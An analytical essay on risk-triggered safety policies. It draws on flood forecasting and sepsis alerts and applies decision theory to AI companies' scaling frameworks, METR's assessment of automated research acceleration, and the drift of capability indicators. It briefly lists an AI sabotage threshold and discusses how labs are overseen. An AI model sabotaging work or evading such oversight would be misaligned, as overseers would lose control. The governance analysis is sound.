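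In May 2021 GloFAS moved from version 2.1 to 3.1, with a different model of how rain becomes river flow. Hossain and colleagues ran both versions on the years 1999 to 2018. On the Ganges at short lead times, the old version overestimated the average flow by 27 percent and the new one by 74 percent. The new version's forecasts for the same conditions were therefore about 37 percent higher on average. A trigger set in cubic metres per second under the old version would have fired more often after the upgrade, even if the river had not changed.

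A general accuracy score would have been misleading here. On a standard scale where 1 is perfect, the new version's score for the Ganges was about 0.1, down from 0.7 for the old one, mostly because of larger bias and variability. But after Hossain and colleagues recalculated the flood thresholds for each version, the new version predicted more of the small and medium floods there, especially more than 10 days ahead. On the Brahmaputra, the old version predicted these floods better. Neither version did well on the most severe floods, for which there were few examples.

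Rerunning both versions of the model on the same past rounds distinguishes a change in the model from a change in the world. Hospitals need the same check when they change their software. The supplement by Finlayson and colleagues describes a model for predicting intensive care deaths that suddenly became less accurate after a switch to a new record system, which stored the same measurements differently.

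| What drifts | Example | What forecasts alone can show | How to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | COVID-19 patients replace surgical patients | A change in how often alerts occur | Compare patients or river levels over time |
| Forecasting model | GloFAS moves to version 3.1 | A sudden change at the upgrade | Run both versions on the same past data |
| Link to the outcome | Fever becomes a weaker sign of bacterial sepsis | Nothing, if the forecasts stay the same | Compare forecasts with outcomes |

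The first and third kinds can occur together, even when the disease itself doesn't change. Patients of many types get the same score, so if a hospital admits more of one type, the share of patients with that score who have sepsis can change even though the risk for each type hasn't.

### When acting changes the outcome

Even with complete records, it can be hard to tell whether an alert was right. Flood triggers based on water level are easier to check, because aid doesn't lower the river and anyone can look up the level afterwards. But when a forecast concerns harm to people, protective measures can reduce the harm it predicts. Hassan notes that the number of people affected by floods in Bangladesh has fallen substantially since 1987, and credits early warnings and protective measures. Forecasts of harm that ignored this protection would increasingly look like false alarms.

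Sepsis alerts can look less or more accurate than they are, because clinicians act on them. If prompt treatment prevents sepsis, a correct alert looks false. An alert may also make a patient without sepsis count as a case, because the definition that Wong, Currey and colleagues used counts a patient as having sepsis only if clinicians order a culture and give antibiotics, which an alert may prompt them to do.

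Suppose 20 of 100 patients with an alert would develop sepsis if nobody responded to it. If early treatment prevents eight of these cases, only 12 are recorded. If the alerts also lead doctors to order cultures and antibiotics for 10 patients whose organs are failing for another reason, and these patients are recorded as having sepsis, the total rises to 22. The alert then appears slightly more accurate than it is, although 18 of the 100 records are misleading.

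Wong, Currey and colleagues acknowledge this risk and give two reasons to think it was small. The recorded rate of sepsis didn't change significantly when the new version arrived, and all four health systems had already used alerts from the old version. But the total in the example above changes by only two, so the rate can stay stable when larger errors cancel out.

### Silent alerts, staggered trials and comparison areas

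The simplest solution is to calculate alerts without showing them to anyone. Dutta and colleagues did this for nearly six months at nine hospitals, so the scores couldn't influence treatment. They found no decline in performance over that period. A silent test measures how well an alert predicts sepsis under ordinary care, but not whether showing it would help patients.

Data from ordinary care also reflect doctors' own suspicions. When Dutta and colleagues used only scores from before the first order for lactic acid, a blood test doctors use when they suspect sepsis, the chance that a patient with sepsis scored higher than one without it fell from 89 to 75 percent. Part of the model's apparent skill therefore came from scores recorded after doctors had begun to investigate.

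To test whether alerts help, *Digital innovation in healthcare* compared the records of 718,000 patients in English hospital groups before and after the groups introduced sepsis screening. The odds of death were 5 to 12 percent lower afterwards, but deaths had already been changing. After adjustment for earlier trends, the reduction was significant in two of the three groups that introduced screening tools. The study also included a group that had adopted electronic records without a screening tool, which helps to separate the effect of screening from that of electronic records. It can't rule out the effects of other changes that happened at the same time as screening.

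Randomisation deals with this problem. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* reports a trial with 598 emergency patients with sepsis. Patients whose doctors and pharmacists received alerts got antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 hours for the rest, and had more days alive and out of hospital over the next four weeks. A trial that counts only patients with sepsis can still mislead if alerts change who receives that diagnosis. Counting deaths among all patients avoids this.

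The SCREEN trial compared hidden and visible alerts on 45 wards in five hospitals. According to *Statistical analysis plan for the Steppedwedge Cluster Randomized trial*, every ward started with hidden alerts, and groups of five wards switched to visible alerts in random order at planned two-month intervals. The hidden alerts ran in the background, so researchers could see what happened when an alert was triggered but nobody received it.

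Critical Care Reviews reports that 3.2 percent of patients on wards with visible alerts died in hospital within 90 days, compared with 3.1 percent on wards without visible alerts, but after adjustment the risk of death was 15 percent lower with visible alerts. The adjustment matters because wards with visible alerts were more common later in the trial, when COVID-19 had changed conditions. Because of the pandemic, the researchers also had to lengthen two trial periods and exclude data from wards that became intensive-care units. So the evidence that the alerts saved lives depends heavily on how well the analysis separated their effect from changes over time.

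The Bangladesh analysis had no comparison group, so it can show that the river rose as forecast, but not how much people benefited from getting aid early. A comparison could use the forecast map that the agencies drew up to choose where to act. The map marked 133 unions (the smallest units of local government) where the flood was likely to damage more than 25 percent of household assets.

A later map, based on the national flood centre's data for 15 July, showed 129 unions above that limit. The forecast total was close to this, but it counted 25 too many unions across three districts and 21 too few across the other two. Many households just below the limit on the forecast map may therefore have faced similar flooding to those just above it. Comparing the two groups could show what early aid achieved near the limit, but not where flooding was worst.

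## What can a risk-triggered safety policy promise?

A policy that acts when forecast risk crosses a trigger can promise a low average loss over many similar decisions, provided the forecasts are right on average on each side of the trigger. It can't promise to prevent a rare disaster. The theory still helps to compare rules for a single irreversible decision, but which rule is better depends on which mistake the policy is meant to avoid, and that choice can't be derived from a theorem.

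### Why low regret doesn't rule out disaster

A regret bound limits how much a rule's total loss can exceed the benchmark's, but not how that excess is spread across rounds. Regret of 100 over 10,000 rounds averages only 0.01 per round, but it could all come from one event with a loss of 100 that the benchmark would have avoided.

Regret bounds also grow with the largest possible loss. For two actions and one forecast profile, Hedge's bound after 10,000 rounds is about 235 times the size of the largest payoff. If that size is the loss from one disaster, the bound allows regret equal to 235 disasters. Running the rule for longer lowers the bound on average regret, but the bound on total regret keeps rising. The rule may do far better than its bound, but its designers can't guarantee that it will.

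Calibration has a similar weakness because it counts every round equally. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a probability of 0.02 on each of 600 occasions. An unprotected event causes a loss of 100 on 599 of them and 100,000 on the other. Protection always costs a tenth of the possible loss, so the trigger is always 0.1 and the decision maker never protects. If 0.02 is the true probability each time, the expected total loss is 3,198. Exact calibration requires only that 12 events occur, on any of the 600 occasions. The total loss is 1,200 if all 12 fall on ordinary occasions and 101,100 if one falls on the costly occasion.

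Forecasts would have to be right on average with each round weighted by its stakes, which offers little reassurance when one round carries most of the stakes.

An irreversible event can also end the process, leaving no later rounds to improve the average. The model of Guo and colleagues, like most online learning, assumes that the rounds continue after a bad outcome. Even a risk of 0.1 percent per round gives a 63 percent chance of at least one irreversible event over 1,000 rounds.

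### Acting once on a forecast that may be wrong

Some theory does deal with one-time decisions. In optimal stopping problems, candidates arrive one at a time, and the decision maker must accept or reject each on the spot. *Optimal Stopping with a Predicted Prior* (2025) studies a version in which the decision maker starts with a possibly wrong prediction of how good the candidates are likely to be.

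Without a prediction, the best method is to reject the first 37 percent of candidates and then accept the first who beats everyone so far. This finds the best candidate with a probability of at least 1/e, or about 0.37. Someone who knows the true distribution of candidates can raise the probability to 0.58 by setting a standard that falls over time. But if the standard is based on a prediction that is far too optimistic, no candidate meets it until it is too late, and the probability can fall to almost zero.

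The researchers call a method's success when the prediction is correct its consistency, and its guaranteed success when the prediction is arbitrarily wrong its robustness. The obvious compromise is to toss a coin at the start to decide whether to trust the prediction. They found a better one, with three phases:

1. At first, reject everyone.
2. In the middle, accept a candidate who beats all earlier ones and also meets the standard set by the prediction.
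3. Near the end, ignore the prediction and accept anyone who beats all earlier candidates.

The timing of the two changes determines the robustness. Someone who rejects the first share λ of the candidates and then takes the next record-breaker finds the best with probability −λ ln λ. This probability is 0.2 when λ is 8 or 77 percent, so for a robustness of 0.2 the middle phase runs between those two points. At worst, a bad prediction makes the decision maker start accepting record-breakers at one of them. The table, calculated from the paper's formula, compares this method with the coin toss.

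| Guaranteed success with a wrong prediction | Success with a correct prediction: three phases | Same, coin toss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.46 |
| 0.30 | 0.51 | 0.41 |
| 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.37 |

Accepting a success probability 0.03 lower in the good case therefore guarantees 0.20 in the bad one. Some loss is unavoidable because no method achieves both 0.58 and 0.37. According to the paper, Kehne and Kesselheim proved a similar impossibility result for the expected value of the accepted candidate.

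A safety policy can borrow the idea of limiting when the forecast determines the action. It could require some precautions regardless of the forecast, and require action on certain direct observations even if the forecast is reassuring. This is only an analogy to the theorem, which assumes independent candidates from one distribution and lets the decision maker see how good each one is. The theorem also guarantees only a minimum chance of finding the best candidate. A rule with a robustness of 0.2 can miss that candidate up to 80 percent of the time, which would be little protection if failure meant catastrophe.

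### Worst cost or worst regret

In the earlier example, protection costs the grower C = 10 and an unprotected event costs L = 100. The forecast is 0.06, but it may be off by up to 0.05 in either direction, so the true chance is between 0.01 and 0.11. Should the grower pay for protection?

| | Cost if the chance is 0.01 | Cost if the chance is 0.11 | Worst cost | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
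| Act | 10 | 10 | 10 | 9 |
| Wait | 1 | 11 | 11 | 1 |

Minimising the worst cost means acting, because 10 is less than 11. Minimising the worst regret means waiting. Someone who acts when the chance is 0.01 pays 9 more than necessary, while someone who waits when the chance is 0.11 pays only 1 more. (Acting with a probability of one in ten would reduce the worst expected regret further, to 0.9.)

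In general, the worst-cost rule compares the top of the range with the trigger C/L, and the worst-regret rule compares the midpoint. So if the forecast can be off by the same amount in either direction, the worst-cost rule lowers the trigger, here from 0.1 to 0.05, but the worst-regret rule leaves it unchanged. The lower trigger is a safety margin, which someone who minimises worst regret has no reason to add unless the possible error is larger in one direction.

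The case for worst cost is strongest when a loss above some level would be unrecoverable. A hospital or a city may be able to absorb ten unnecessary precautions but not one disaster, and after a disaster it would not help to know that the decision was nearly as good as the alternative. Worst cost also ranks two options the same way whatever other options are available.

Worst regret lacks that property. Suppose the grower could also buy insurance that costs 22 and pays 300 after an event. Its expected cost is 20 at a chance of 0.01 and 0 at a chance of 0.11. The worst regrets are then 10 for acting, 11 for waiting and 19 for insurance, so the grower should now act, even though insurance has the largest worst regret and the costs of acting and waiting have not changed.

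Worst regret has the advantage of counting what precaution gives up. The worst-cost rule would still require protection if the lower end of the range were zero, or if protection left the grower only a penny better off in the bad case. A policy that applied the worst-cost rule to every conceivable danger would rarely do anything but take precautions. That seems too cautious for harms that people can recover from and decisions they will face again.

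The two criteria lead to the same decision more often when a harm is rare and poorly understood. If the chance of harm could be anything from 0 to b, the worst-cost rule acts when b is above C/L, and the worst-regret rule acts when b is above twice C/L. Suppose a disaster would cost 1,000 times as much as protection, and the only evidence is a run of n similar rounds without one. The usual 95 percent upper limit on the chance is about 3/n, so waiting is justified after about 3,000 such rounds under worst cost and 1,500 under worst regret. Few decision makers facing a new danger have a record of even 1,500 rounds, so on this evidence alone they would act under both criteria.

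### The triggers in AI safety frameworks

Several AI companies have adopted policies that require stronger safeguards once their models become capable enough to cause severe harm. The latest version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, has four thresholds.

| Threshold | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| Helping people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons | Measured capability |
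| Replacing the scarce experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | Measured capability, and a judgement of what a well-funded team could do with it |
| Being able to sabotage high-stakes work, deliberately or not | Capability, access, and a judgement of whether sabotage is plausible |
| Automating or dramatically accelerating research | Measured or expected progress, and a judgement of what caused it |

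Only the last explicitly allows a forecast to trigger it. Anthropic will consider the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at up to about five times the cost. The threshold is also met if the company observes or expects progress in AI capabilities at double the earlier rate, and automation is plausibly a large part of the reason. Doubling means two years of progress in one, so if a normal year brings a ninefold gain in effective computing power, a year at the doubled rate would bring an 81-fold gain.

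None of the four thresholds is a probability of harm, and the policy doesn't quantify the losses from acting or from waiting. The theorems about calibrated forecasts therefore don't apply directly to these triggers. Someone would first have to state how likely a model at the threshold is to cause a catastrophe under specified safeguards.

Other organisations' frameworks also rely mainly on capability. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tied safeguards to "High" and "Critical" levels of capability, with an internal group advising the company's leaders. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as revised in September 2025, used tests to give warning before a model reached a critical level. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, made more use of forecasts. It asked companies to estimate when they would have a model above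 the highest risk tier reached so far, and accepted estimates in the form of time ranges or probability distributions. It also called for independent outside evaluators, with some exceptions.

Anthropic's own experts assess the risks and draft a report every three to six months. The chief executive and the responsible scaling officer then approve it and decide what to do about the models. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, normally receive the report only after this approval. The board and the trust must also approve the report if the case for going ahead depends heavily on competitors' models being dangerous too.

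Outside review is mandatory if a model has crossed the automated research threshold and the public report leaves out important information. Anthropic decides whether the model has crossed the threshold, and its officers or oversight bodies decide whether the omissions are important. The trust can also demand a review at any time. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, describes the reports as a welcome gain in transparency but notes that they still depend largely on self-reporting.

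### A threshold that may already have been crossed

The automated research threshold had its first serious test in the autumn of 2026. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Anthropic said in August that it didn't believe its models had reached the threshold, and invited METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to look into the claim. METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff.

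The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR also concluded that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration.

The threshold is a factor of 2, so the case resembles the grower's. Taken at face value, 1.9 falls just short. The top of the range, 2.8, is well above the threshold, so someone guarding against the worst case would act. The midpoint is 2.15, so someone minimising their worst regret would also act, if the harm from waiting rises in a straight line with the rate of progress. The policy doesn't state how confident Anthropic must be that progress has doubled, so whoever reads the evidence has to choose the criterion.

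Readers have reached different conclusions. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Cotra (2026) went further in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, judging that the threshold for dramatic acceleration appeared to have been crossed. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study. Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing, which Cotra quotes, said the company "may imminently meet" that threshold.

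METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check that evidence. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a reply quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing the causes of the speedup would show other companies how to go faster. That concern is reasonable, but the redactions leave the public in the position of a decision maker with forecast-only feedback.

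### When the indicator itself drifts

METR's best-known indicator is the time horizon, the length of task that an AI system can complete at a given success rate, usually 50 percent. Task length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), adds in its full title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the original horizon doubled every four months, and the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones.

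A trigger based on such an indicator can move for the same three reasons as a flood or sepsis trigger. One is that the models change, which the indicator is supposed to measure. Another is that the test changes. When METR (2026) revised its set of tasks in January, the estimated doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 to 89 days, which METR attributed partly to a slightly different mix of difficulty in the new tasks. A doubling time of 109 days implies growth by a factor of 3.2 over six months, compared with 4.2 for 89 days.

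The link between the score and real capability can change too. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of the results useful. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* warns that progress may have sped up less on tasks whose answers are hard to check than in programming and mathematics. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the gap between benchmark trends and real work inside AI companies is widening.

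Even with a stable test, the level of a model's time horizon is less certain than the trend across models. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version. But a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 up or down. If horizons double every four months, that would shift the date at which a model crosses a fixed level by almost five months either way.

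Suppose a company's policy is to strengthen safeguards at a fixed horizon of 40 hours. To allow for both the factor of 2.3 and growth since the last measurement, the company would need to act once the last measured horizon reaches the level in the table.

| Age of the measurement | Act at a measured horizon of |
|---|---|
| New | 17 hours |
| 3 months | 10 hours |
| 6 months | 6 hours |
| 12 months | 2 hours |

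The calculation assumes that the horizon doubles no faster than every four months. That assumption is a forecast, and forecasts in this field have proved inaccurate. Zvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up research by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026.

Anthropic's early policy set a fixed margin of this kind by requiring evaluations to leave a sixfold buffer in computing power before a model reached a dangerous level. The company dropped the requirement in October 2024 because, according to its record of changes to the policy (Anthropic, 2026), its methods couldn't predict with confidence how large a buffer it needed. When the right number is hard to choose, it is better to keep a margin and review it often than to have none, because having no margin amounts to choosing a factor of 1.

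### Which design choices have a theorem behind them

Five features could make a triggered policy more reliable. A mathematical result supports part of each recommendation, and the rest is judgement.

| Feature | What follows from a theorem | What remains judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Independent outcome data | Forecasts alone can't show that forecasts are calibrated | Which outcomes to record, and how closely they relate to the harm |
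| Recalibration dates | When frequencies drift, old data eventually add more error than they remove | How fast conditions are changing |
| Margins that widen with age | They minimise the worst cost if there is a known limit on drift | The limit, and whether worst cost is the right criterion |
| Rules fixed in advance | With one exactly calibrated forecaster, a fixed rule has the same total cost in any order | When a rule is so outdated that changing it is worth the risk |
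| Forecaster separate from decision maker | A calibrated forecaster with its own interests can steer decisions by pooling cases | Who is independent enough, and what they need to see |

Outcome data are the most valuable of these, but nobody can collect a useful sample of catastrophes. A policy can instead use data on lesser outcomes, such as security incidents or how often AI agents complete real research tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its agents' success rate on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23 to 46 percent between March and October 2026. In a breakdown by type of task, the success rate ranged from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing code to run finished models. OpenAI argues that the law should require AI companies to track and publish such indicators. These data could show whether a benchmark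 still predicts real research ability, but not whether that ability will lead to disaster.

For setting recalibration dates, the sliding-window bound derived earlier implies that drift eight times as fast calls for a window a quarter as long, which makes the estimates noisier. Anthropic faced a similar trade-off in 2024, when it extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six because rushed tests were of lower quality. Whether six months is still short enough depends on how fast one judges the models to be improving. A report can also describe the situation up to 30 days before its publication, so the evidence could be seven months old when the next report appears. If the horizon doubled every four months, it would have grown by a factor of 3.4 in that time. Anthropic's policy reduces this problem by requiring extra analysis when a new model is significantly more capable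 or poses significantly greater risks.

The theorem about fixed rules applies only while the forecasts keep their meaning, which an upgrade like the one to the flood model can change. Anthropic has revised its definition of dramatic acceleration twice since February 2026, in April and July. The July version excludes cases in which AI greatly speeds up research but overall progress is constant or slowing. Anthropic's reason, that such a trend might continue without accelerating, fits the purpose of the threshold. Still, a company that redefines a threshold while approaching it will struggle to show that it would have acted under the old definition.

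Opinions differ on how harmful this flexibility is. Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that the February 2026 rewrite broke promises that many people had relied on. GovAI thinks it is better on balance for the company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it wouldn't follow. One compromise would be to let the rules change but publish the verdict under both the old and new definitions for at least one reporting period. This would show whether the change had affected the decision, though it would not bind the company.

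Separating the forecaster from the decision maker is harder when only the company has the data. McCandlish, who publicly defended the redactions, is the responsible scaling officer, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. So the same two people, the officer and the chief executive, approve the risk assessment and decide whether to go ahead. METR adds a second judgement. It is funded by donations and accepts no payment from the companies it evaluates, although they give it free access to their models. An outside evaluator would be a stronger check if it had to record its own estimate before learning the company's conclusion, and if the company could not decide alone when a review was needed.

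### False alarms and the case for waiting

Every margin causes false alarms. If the measured horizon is correct, a company that divides its trigger by 2.3 will act almost five months too early. A safety policy that often stops work for no visible reason may also lose support, like the sepsis alerts that one hospital switched off.

Acting may also prevent only a share s of the loss, which raises the trigger from C/L to C/(sL). If protection saved only half the grower's crop, the trigger would rise from 0.1 to 0.2. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while less careful ones continued, the world could end up less safe, which would make s negative. Its policy therefore commits it to delay mainly when it has a clear lead or when all its relevant competitors have strong safeguards. This argument depends on a forecast of what competitors would do, and a company that wants to continue has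 an incentive to make that forecast pessimistic. The argument applies much less to precautions such as better security or monitoring, which don't require a company to fall behind.

The best argument for waiting is that better evidence may arrive. Suppose the chance of a harmful event over some period is either 0.02 or 0.22, with equal probability, so the forecast is 0.12. Acting now costs 10, and never acting costs 12 on average. If the grower could learn the true chance immediately, they would pay 10 for protection in the dangerous case and accept an expected loss of 2 in the other, for an average cost of 6.

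Information that arrives later is worth less because the grower is exposed in the meantime. If the risk is spread evenly over the period and the answer arrives after a fraction f of it, the average cost is about 6 + 11f. Waiting is better than acting now only if the answer arrives within about the first third of the period. A low average cost does not protect someone who could not survive the event. That person should take the precaution first and drop it if the evidence is reassuring.

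Waiting for direct evidence is most reasonable when the evidence is due by a known date, the harm is recoverable and the precaution would be hard to undo. It is least reasonable when only the disaster itself would provide decisive evidence. AI developers often face situations between these extremes. A test of whether agents can do a particular kind of research may take weeks, and its result could justify lifting a restriction. But a company could also have put temporary safeguards in place in the two days it took to run a survey, or in the months it takes to write a report.
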